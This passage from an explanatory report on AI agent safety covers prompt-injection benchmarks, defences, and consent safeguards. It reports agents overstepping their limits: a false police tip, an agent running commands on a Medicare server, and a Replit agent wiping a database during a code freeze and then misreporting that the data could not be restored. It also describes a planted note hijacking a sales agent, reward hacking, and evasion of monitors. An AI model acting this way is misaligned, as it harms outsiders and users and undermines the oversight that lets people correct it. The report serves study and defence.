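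The zeros for auto mode also need to be interpreted carefully. No successes in 1,100 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Attempts at the same scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count scenarios, and no successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a rate of almost 3%. Similar statistical uncertainty applies to an earlier browser test, in which attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported that result in July and suggested that the model might have solved the problem for browsers. More importantly for auto mode, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test shows that auto mode stops those attacks, but an attacker who could practise against auto mode itself might do better.

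### A stronger attacker

Anthropic's coding tests show how much that could matter. Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios, and had trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
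| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 looked about three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 nine times out of ten. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every model. A low success rate therefore partly reflects the attacker's skill, and nobody has published a comparably strong attack on the computer-use scenarios in the same document.

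The figures for Fable 5.1 also include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate safeguard detects a possible cybersecurity risk. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In the browser test, older models accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. The cybersecurity safeguard had thus made the product easier to attack in another way. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

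### The Gray Swan benchmark

Tests that developers run on their own models are hard to compare with each other, but Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark applies the same attacks to models from several companies. People wrote the attacks in public competitions, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. These attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, with outcomes such as data theft, deleted data and unintended payments. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped create the benchmark.

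| Chance that an attack succeeds within | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their probes but with other blocking classifiers. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable during computer use, where the attack success rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use.

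Anthropic published these results, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse relative to the others. The results also depend on the set of attacks used. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September figure was 4.8%, but it covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test conditions also changed.

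### Newer models and other companies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Cross reports OpenAI's own scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection, which comes in the message to the model, and 97.13% against indirect injection, which comes in content the agent reads, like the email above. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect injection isn't comparable with Anthropic's figures, because the attacks and tasks were different.

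*FrontierBreach*, an outside test of Google's newest models, plants injections in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its maker, PromptArmor, sells protection against such attacks and describes the test as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model resists most published attacks but is not immune.

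### Why a small rate still matters

If $n$ agents each read a planted instruction that succeeds with average probability $q$, the expected number of successes is $nq$. Fable 5.1's computer-use result was 2 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. At that rate, a thousand attacks would produce 0.7 successes on average, and a million would produce about 700.

An attacker who needs only one success can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the pass@k formula gives the attacker's chance of at least one success:

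| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Fable 5.1, computer use) | 0.7% | 7% | 51% |
| 2.64% (Fable 5.1, browser without safeguards) | 23% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula overstates how fast the risk grows. In some scenarios, attacks fail however often the attacker tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

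The expected number, $nq$, is the same even if the outcomes aren't independent, but the pattern of harm changes. Agents that run the same model tend to react alike to the same email, so most malicious emails might achieve nothing while one that works could succeed in hundreds of inboxes. The test rates also come from skilled attackers, and no one knows how many such attacks agents meet in ordinary use, so these calculations illustrate the effect of scale but don't predict the number of victims.

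### Training models to resist

The most direct defence is to make the model less likely to follow planted instructions. Because attackers invent new wording, developers need to keep training on new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack others through self-play, in which models practise against each other. OpenAI then used it to make its other models more robust. It built the attacking model because human testers couldn't find weaknesses fast enough and its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

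Training has the advantage of working in any harness. It may also explain much of the progress between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, although Anthropic's results don't separate the effect of training from other changes. But training only makes a model more likely to resist. The stronger version of Shade raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% on the same 40 scenarios. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

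Developers can also write a rule against following such orders into the model's instructions. Reco, a security company, tested this on a sales agent running a Claude Fable model in Salesforce. Under its instructions, the model had to treat text in customer records as data, never follow orders in it, and flag any it found. Reco planted a fake internal note in one record, with a request to look up a different company's deals. The model ran the query, and its output described this as a check for an existing deal before drafting the follow-up. One example from a vendor doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that an explicit rule isn't enough. The planted request was also harder to recognise than an obviously hostile command because it looked like a sensible part of the job.

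### Scanning what comes in and what goes out

A classifier can check each screenshot or page before the model acts on it. How much this helps depends heavily on the classifier's quality. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each test environment. The attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the company's first safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

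Scanning has been less useful for the newest models' work on graphical screens. The probes didn't change the computer-use results of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but so few attacks succeeded that there was little left to block. When Sonnet 5 ran without reasoning first, the probes reduced its attack success rate from 4.86% to 1.04%.

The main objection to using a classifier is that it also has to interpret the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text that gets past it. A strict classifier will also block harmless pages, because so many contain instructions. Auto mode's second classifier partly addresses the first problem by checking the action instead of the text. A request to forward a month of email is suspicious even if the sentence that prompted it looks innocent. If each classifier missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But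 an attack that resembles routine business might fool both, just as Reco's planted note fooled the model.

### Separating planning from reading

Another design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or pages. For the inbox task, the plan would be to fetch the messages, have the second model summarise them and show the user the result. The hidden sentence could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the agent forward anything, because the plan has no forwarding step and the planning model never receives the sentence.

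When a later step depends on what the second model finds, the harness can restrict what that model passes back. In the calendar example, the planner needs only the times of existing meetings, so if the harness accepts nothing except times, an attacker can't use the reply to send the planner an order.

This protection is stronger in principle than training or scanning because it doesn't rely on recognising an attack. But it doesn't protect the values the plan uses. If the plan is to pay an invoice, the account number still comes from the document, and the attacker only has to change that number. It also can't handle requests such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the plan depends on what the email says.

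A design that keeps the planner from reading untrusted text fits screen control especially poorly, because the planner has to read the latest screenshot to choose each click. The design works much better for tasks that an agent can do through an API in a known order than for browsing unfamiliar websites.

### Restricting access

The remaining defence is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do. A user can give the agent a separate browser profile without personal logins. A developer can restrict the agent to certain websites or give it an email account that can read but not send. The harness or the account enforces these limits, so they still apply if the model follows the planted instruction. In Reco's test, a tool that could look up only the customer in question would have made the injected query harmless.

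The limits have to cover every route, including the shell. Attackers can get around a list of approved websites by posting reviews, comments or shared documents on sites the user trusts. A harness can hold certain actions until the user approves them, but this helps only if the user recognizes a harmful one.

Every restriction also makes the agent somewhat less useful. An agent that can't send email can't answer it, and one without the user's logins can't file an expense claim. The inbox summary is an easy case because the agent can do it without sending anything. A user who also wants the agent to reply to the messages has to give it private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out, all at the same time.

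## What happens when an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do?

An agent that manages an inbox can forward the wrong message even when nobody has planted instructions in the text it reads. Scanning pages for planted instructions doesn't prevent this, because the agent chooses the harmful action itself.

### Mistakes, broad readings and workarounds

Suppose a user writes, "Send the March invoice to Anna and clear out the old drafts." The agent could go wrong in several ways:

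- **Mistake:** It sends the invoice to a different Anna in the address book. The action is the one the user wanted, but the target is wrong.
- **Over-broad reading:** It deletes every draft, including a contract that the user started yesterday. The instruction could mean that, but the user didn't.
- **Workaround:** The mail program refuses to delete drafts in a folder shared with a colleague, so the agent finds the colleague's password in a note and logs in with it.

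The workaround differs from the other two because the agent carries on after meeting a limit. But a limit isn't always easy to recognise. A deletion may be refused because of a temporary fault, in which case trying again is sensible, or because of a rule, in which case the agent should stop. The model receives both as an error in a tool result, and its training in recovering from errors may encourage it to try again.

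Agents that interpret a request broadly often do no harm. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to look at a program's dependencies, the other software it relies on, to find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared. Willison left the computer for a few minutes and came back to find the agent opening windows in Firefox and then Safari to reproduce the fault. It controlled the browsers through the shell, though nobody had told it to use one and Willison hadn't thought it could. The agent was only investigating the fault, but it could just as easily have opened a browser logged in to a bank or an email account.

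### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness statement about a real, unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model's job in an automated test at Anthropic was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about the murder and had a form for tips.

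The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and named the street given on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

This was an over-broad reading of the instructions, because the model didn't have to get around any restriction. A tip doesn't delete or damage anything, so the instructions, taken literally, allowed it. A person would have recognised that a false statement to the police could do harm. The test's design also contributed, because filling in the form is an obvious choice for a model that has to invent a task for a page meant mainly to collect witness statements. Anthropic could have avoided the risk to outsiders by using stored copies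 of websites, as World of Bits did in 2017.

Police said the tip was flagged as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they still objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". A more convincing tip that got past the filter could have wasted detectives' time or drawn attention to an innocent person.

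Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports, and published its findings two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

### Anthropic's other cases

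The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed together. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token (here, an access code) or a fee
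- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Most of these are workarounds. The exception is the second category, which includes the police tip and a case described in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). In that case, the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. Submitting a form has very different consequences from filling it in, but may take the agent only one more click.

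Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and it considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Outsiders can't check that judgement very well, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

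Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one new monitor, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help with some of the workarounds, but it might not have stopped the police tip, because the agent was supposed to have internet access and its most unusual action was filling in a public form.

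### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into a website run by the Australian government a month before the police tip. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary task, researching medical spending. The agent was internal and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

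The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back.

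Information Age quotes OpenAI as finding no evidence that the agent read patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access. The breach wasn't the agent's only unauthorised access in Australia that month. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached four government systems.

This is clearly a workaround. The agent could have completed the task, perhaps less thoroughly, with published statistics, and it had already been refused non-public data once. It is also much more serious than the false tip, because the agent ran its own instructions on somebody else's server. But the incident is weak evidence about what ChatGPT subscribers should expect, because the agent lacked the public product's safeguards.

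OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began the review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a separate incident in July. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

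| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Company found it | 28 September, after 72 days | by 12 August, within 55 days |
| Company told the organisation | 7 October, after 81 days | 10 September, after 84 days |

In both cases the affected organisation learned of the incident from the AI company, not from its own systems. Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic found the tip. OpenAI, by contrast, had known about the breach for about a month before it told Services Australia. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

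Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged both the unauthorised access and the poor handling of it, and promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

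### A deleted database

Those incidents happened during companies' own tests and affected outsiders. In July 2025, an agent deleted its own user's data. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code for people who may not be programmers. The case is unusually well documented because Lemkin posted publicly about the work as he did it, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed what had happened.

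Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change anything, and had told the agent not to act without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed the deletion but wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

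The agent blamed the deletion on panic after a database query returned nothing. This explanation deserves little weight, because a model that is asked why it did something produces a plausible account from the history, just as models did when they wrote reasoning for other people's recorded clicks. The records show only that the agent ran a destructive command despite an explicit instruction not to.

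The agent could do this because the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Its account still had permission to change the live database, and the harness ran the command. Masad apologised, and Replit began to separate the development database from the live one. With separate databases, the same command during development would have destroyed only test data. Replit also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything.

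### Does training encourage workarounds?

One possible cause of workarounds is the practice stage of training, in which a script scores only the final state. Suppose a model attempts a task 16 times, and a permission error blocks the normal route. In 12 attempts it stops and reports the problem, and the script gives it 0 because the required file isn't there. In the other 4 it gets around the error, produces the file and receives 1. The earlier formula gives every action in the workaround attempts about +1.73 and every action in the attempts that stopped about −0.58. Training would push the model towards the workaround, even though nobody intended to reward it.

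A developer can change this by giving credit for stopping or by penalising violations. Let $q$ be the chance that the workaround produces the right final state, $d$ the chance that the grader detects it, $c$ the penalty and $h$ the credit for stopping and reporting the obstacle. The workaround earns more on average if

$$q - dc > h$$

A script that checks only for the finished file catches no violations ($d = 0$) and gives no credit for stopping ($h = 0$), so the workaround has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of success. If stopping earned half credit and the workaround succeeded 80% of the time, a penalty of 1 would remove the advantage only if the grader caught at least 30% of violations. Training on impossible tasks like those in OSWorld would reward stopping, but these don't cover tasks that are possible only by a forbidden route, where the agent may still produce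 the file the script checks for.

This shows how training could produce workarounds, but the evidence that it did so in these incidents is much weaker. The most relevant experiment is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended work. The researchers gave an experimental model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from the development of Claude. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, none of which the researchers had trained it to do.

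The experiment supports the idea that rewarding a model for one kind of misconduct can lead to other kinds. But the researchers set out to make cheating likely, and cheating a grader is different from overriding a website's access limits to finish a user's research. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, give only one credit for stopping at a limit, and compare how they behave afterwards.

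The Hugging Face break-in offers some indirect evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August 2026 and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, which fits a model trained to pursue scores. But METR inferred this motive partly from the agents' written reasoning, which isn't always a reliable guide to what caused an action. Such inferences may also become harder to make. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring.

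Another test based on the Hugging Face incident gives models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and records whether they go beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards of the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so overreach evidently isn't an unavoidable result of training agents to finish tasks. But OpenAI changed many things between the models, so the comparison doesn't show what made the difference.

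Another possible cause is that a model may believe it is in a simulation where nothing it does can hurt anyone. Anthropic tested this in its September assessment of the earlier cybersecurity incidents by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so at least in that case, the mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

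The same assessment found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and hadn't hidden any evidence. Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for the most serious actions, but the later cases show that agents can overreach in milder ways without such an instruction. The agent that filed the police tip was only supposed to try out web pages.

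The training explanation also fits some incidents better than others. It fits the Medicare agent, which was refused and looked for another way in. It explains less about the police tip, where the agent faced no obstacle, and almost nothing about an invoice sent to the wrong Anna.

### What OpenAI's safety benchmark measures

OpenAI has an internal benchmark for harm during computer use. Lower scores are better.

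| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 22.0% comes from tasks that OpenAI describes as "adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior", so it doesn't measure how often the model causes harm in ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent would overstep in 50 of 10,000 ordinary tasks, a rate of 0.5%. If a tester picked 200 risky tasks from the 10,000, including 40 of those 50, the same agent would score 20%.

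The conditions also differed from ordinary use. To compare models from two companies, OpenAI ran them all in the same simple harness, without the confirmation rules and automatic review that normally protect its users. The scores therefore reflect the models more than the products built on them. With automatic review, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 4.3%.

The table has limits even as a ranking. As with the Gray Swan attacks, the way the tasks were selected can put particular models at a disadvantage, and OpenAI doesn't say which models it used to select them or how many tasks there were. If there were 200, the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 would be four tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to attribute to chance, but OpenAI designed the test, chose the tasks and developed the winning model.

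How often an agent overreaches can depend more on the situation than on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on this benchmark and went beyond its target in 48% of the hard cybersecurity tasks, but it scored 0.29% on another internal benchmark, which measures attempts to circumvent restrictions. None of these figures alone is the model's overall rate of overreach.

*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025), an academic benchmark built on OSWorld, has 150 tasks that cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. The agents it tested, which ran on models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, occasionally took unsafe actions even when neither the user nor an attacker wanted any harm. This confirms that the problem also occurs outside OpenAI's test, but the results can't be used to check the ranking above because the models are too old.

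### From staged tests to everyday use

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview show that rates of misbehaviour can be much higher in staged tests than in monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that the model behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of certain programming tests, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In these "prefill" tests, the testers write the beginning of the model's response and the model continues from there. Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

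The monitoring figures are closer to everyday use, but they count responses and not tasks. A long task can take hundreds of responses. If each one independently had a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, the chance of at least one such response in a task of 318 responses would be

$$1 - 0.9999^{318} \approx 3.1\%$$

The true share of tasks is probably well below this, because 0.01% is an upper limit and an agent that gets around a restriction once may do so several times in the same task. But the calculation shows why a rate that is tiny per response may not be tiny per task.

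Incident counts based on monitoring also leave out anything the monitoring missed. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip in its own logs, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs.

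## What keeps the user in charge, and how well does it work?

The false police tip and the Medicare breach came to light weeks after the agents had acted. Consumer products are designed to catch harmful actions earlier. They limit which apps, sites and accounts the agent can use, then contain its actions in a sandbox, then ask the user for confirmation. Some products hand control to the user for passwords and payments. The user can also stop the agent at any point, and logs and undo help if an action has already gone through.

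### Access to apps, sites and accounts

Agents that control a desktop usually need approval for each application. Copilot asks before it controls an app, and GitHub lets users review or reset the apps they have chosen to always allow. Codex also asks about each app, but OpenAI doesn't let it operate terminal apps or Codex itself, since either could offer a way around its security rules. It also can't approve the computer's own security prompts. Claude asks about each app too. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, trading and cryptocurrency apps are off limits by default, and users can block others.

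Approving one app can still let Claude affect another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't keep the link from opening. A link that acts as soon as it opens, such as a one-click unsubscribe, would still take effect.

Browser agents need approval for the sites they visit. ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, has a browser that runs on a remote computer. By default, it asks before visiting each new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can instead have ChatGPT check each address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Gemini in Chrome shows the user a plan and waits for them to click "Start Task", but Gemini chooses the sites. *Architecting Security for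 Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate check on whether each site is relevant to the task, which makes it harder for text on a shop's page to send the agent to the user's bank.

The products differ most in which accounts the agent can use at the start. Gemini can work in the user's own Chrome, where it can use every site the user is signed in to. ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and starts with no logins. But once the user signs in to a site there, the login stays active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so the agent's access can grow with each task.

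### The sandbox

Codex normally runs shell commands in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex must ask for approval before it edits files outside the project's folder or runs a command that needs the network. Most of its work stays inside these limits and needs no approval.

The user loses much of this protection when the model controls their real applications. Anthropic states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the desktop, and warns that computer use works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". In Codex, the sandbox still applies to commands, but a click in a desktop app can change things outside the project.

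A remote browser keeps the agent away from the user's files, but an order placed through it still reaches the shop and charges the card, so the later safeguards have to handle purchases.

### One purchase in six products

Suppose a user asks for a printer cartridge, for no more than $40, from an online shop where the user has an account. The agent has to open the shop, sign in, choose a cartridge and place the order. These are the pauses that the companies describe, including those in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*:

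| Product | Opening the shop | Signing in | Placing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | asks to control the browser | no pause listed | no pause listed |
| Codex, desktop control | asks to use the browser | user should stay present | may ask; user should stay present |
| Claude, desktop control | asks to use the browser | training discourages entering sensitive data | training discourages transferring funds |
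| Claude in Chrome, manual mode | asks for approval | asks before entering sensitive data | does not make purchases |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | asks about the new site | user fills in a secure form | asks in the chat |
| Gemini in Chrome | shows a plan and waits | asks to use a saved password | may ask the user to take over |

Users can check the last step more directly when the agent hands it over than when it asks them about it. When Gemini hands over, the user sees the shop's checkout page, with the total and any pre-ticked extras. If ChatGPT asks a question in chat, the user has only the agent's account of the page unless they open the browser to check.

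Handover can also keep passwords away from the model. In ChatGPT, a separate model checks the sign-in page for signs of phishing, and then a form sends the password directly to the remote browser. Google's password manager signs in without giving Gemini the password. Developers who build their own harness may not have a form like ChatGPT's, and Anthropic suggests that they put the username and password in the prompt if Claude has to log in.

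Handing control to the user can fail for technical reasons. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that, in testing, the cloud browser sometimes prompted the user to take over while its interface was frozen.

The pauses also vary in how firmly the software enforces them. Chrome compares each address with a fixed list of banking and medical sites, so that pause doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A "Place order" button is harder to recognise, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" there. Google lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes and holds the user responsible if it happens. Claude in Chrome doesn't make purchases in any mode, but one mode has no automatic checks, so the ban presumably depends on Claude's training in that mode.

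None of these products is required to pause before choosing the cartridge. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 user study, reports that people were frustrated when an agent picked one of several valid options without consulting them, even though OpenAI's Operator did ask before placing an order.

### Stopping, checking and undoing

Every product here lets the user interrupt a task, but stopping the browser doesn't always stop the task. If Google's assistant Gemini Spark is using Chrome and the user presses Stop in the side panel, Spark may look for another way to continue, such as a remote browser. To cancel everything, the user has to press a different Stop button in Spark's text box. A stop button is also useful only if someone is watching, and ChatGPT's cloud browser continues after the user has closed the computer.

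Logs help the user find out afterwards what the agent did. Chrome lists each step as it happens and marks in the browsing history which sites Gemini visited. For companies, OpenAI records the request, tool activity, approvals and results in Codex's logs. OpenAI's own security team uses these logs to tell honest mistakes from real threats. But logs can have large gaps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* notes that the old ChatGPT agent's compliance logs included the conversation but not individual actions, such as which button the agent pressed. In Codex, changes made through a desktop app may not show up for review until the app saves them to a file that the project tracks.

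Undo is the least reliable safeguard because it depends on the system the agent acted on. Replit could restore Lemkin's database, but no agent can recall a sent email, and only the shop can cancel the cartridge order. Designers therefore add more safeguards before irreversible actions. Anthropic requires explicit permission before Cowork permanently deletes a file. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

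### Approval by habit

More approval prompts don't necessarily make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system's reviewer uses up attention on routine requests and has too little left for the one dangerous action, even though that system seems more careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. With very few prompts, however, the dangerous action may never reach the reviewer.

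Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous. The rejection rate is more informative because users evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

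In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task, and the research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these prompts with automatic review, so an independent replication would be valuable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes routinely planting known errors in agents' output to check whether users still catch them.

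In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information, with some cases involving both.

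Letting users write permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily stop them from approving actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could set a category of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 actions in this group that went beyond the task, users had approved 133 at the prompt. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked every excessive action involving that data and nothing the task needed. Three other categories included both necessary and excessive actions, so no fixed rule would have suited them.

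Software could also learn to answer permission prompts for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted people's permission choices with 94.4% accuracy for its high-confidence predictions. But it also found that people grant more access than necessary, and a model that imitates their choices will do the same. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so past approvals aren't a reliable record of what users wanted.

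Human supervision can still help. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when supervising an agent. But supervising also divided their attention. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

### What a confirmation leaves out

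Even an attentive user can judge only what the confirmation prompt shows. Suppose the agent asks, "Place the order for one printer cartridge at $34?" If it overlooked a pre-ticked subscription on the checkout page, its question will omit the subscription, and a user who says yes will approve it unknowingly. A harness can reduce this risk by showing the user the checkout page, or by using ordinary code to read the items and total from the page.

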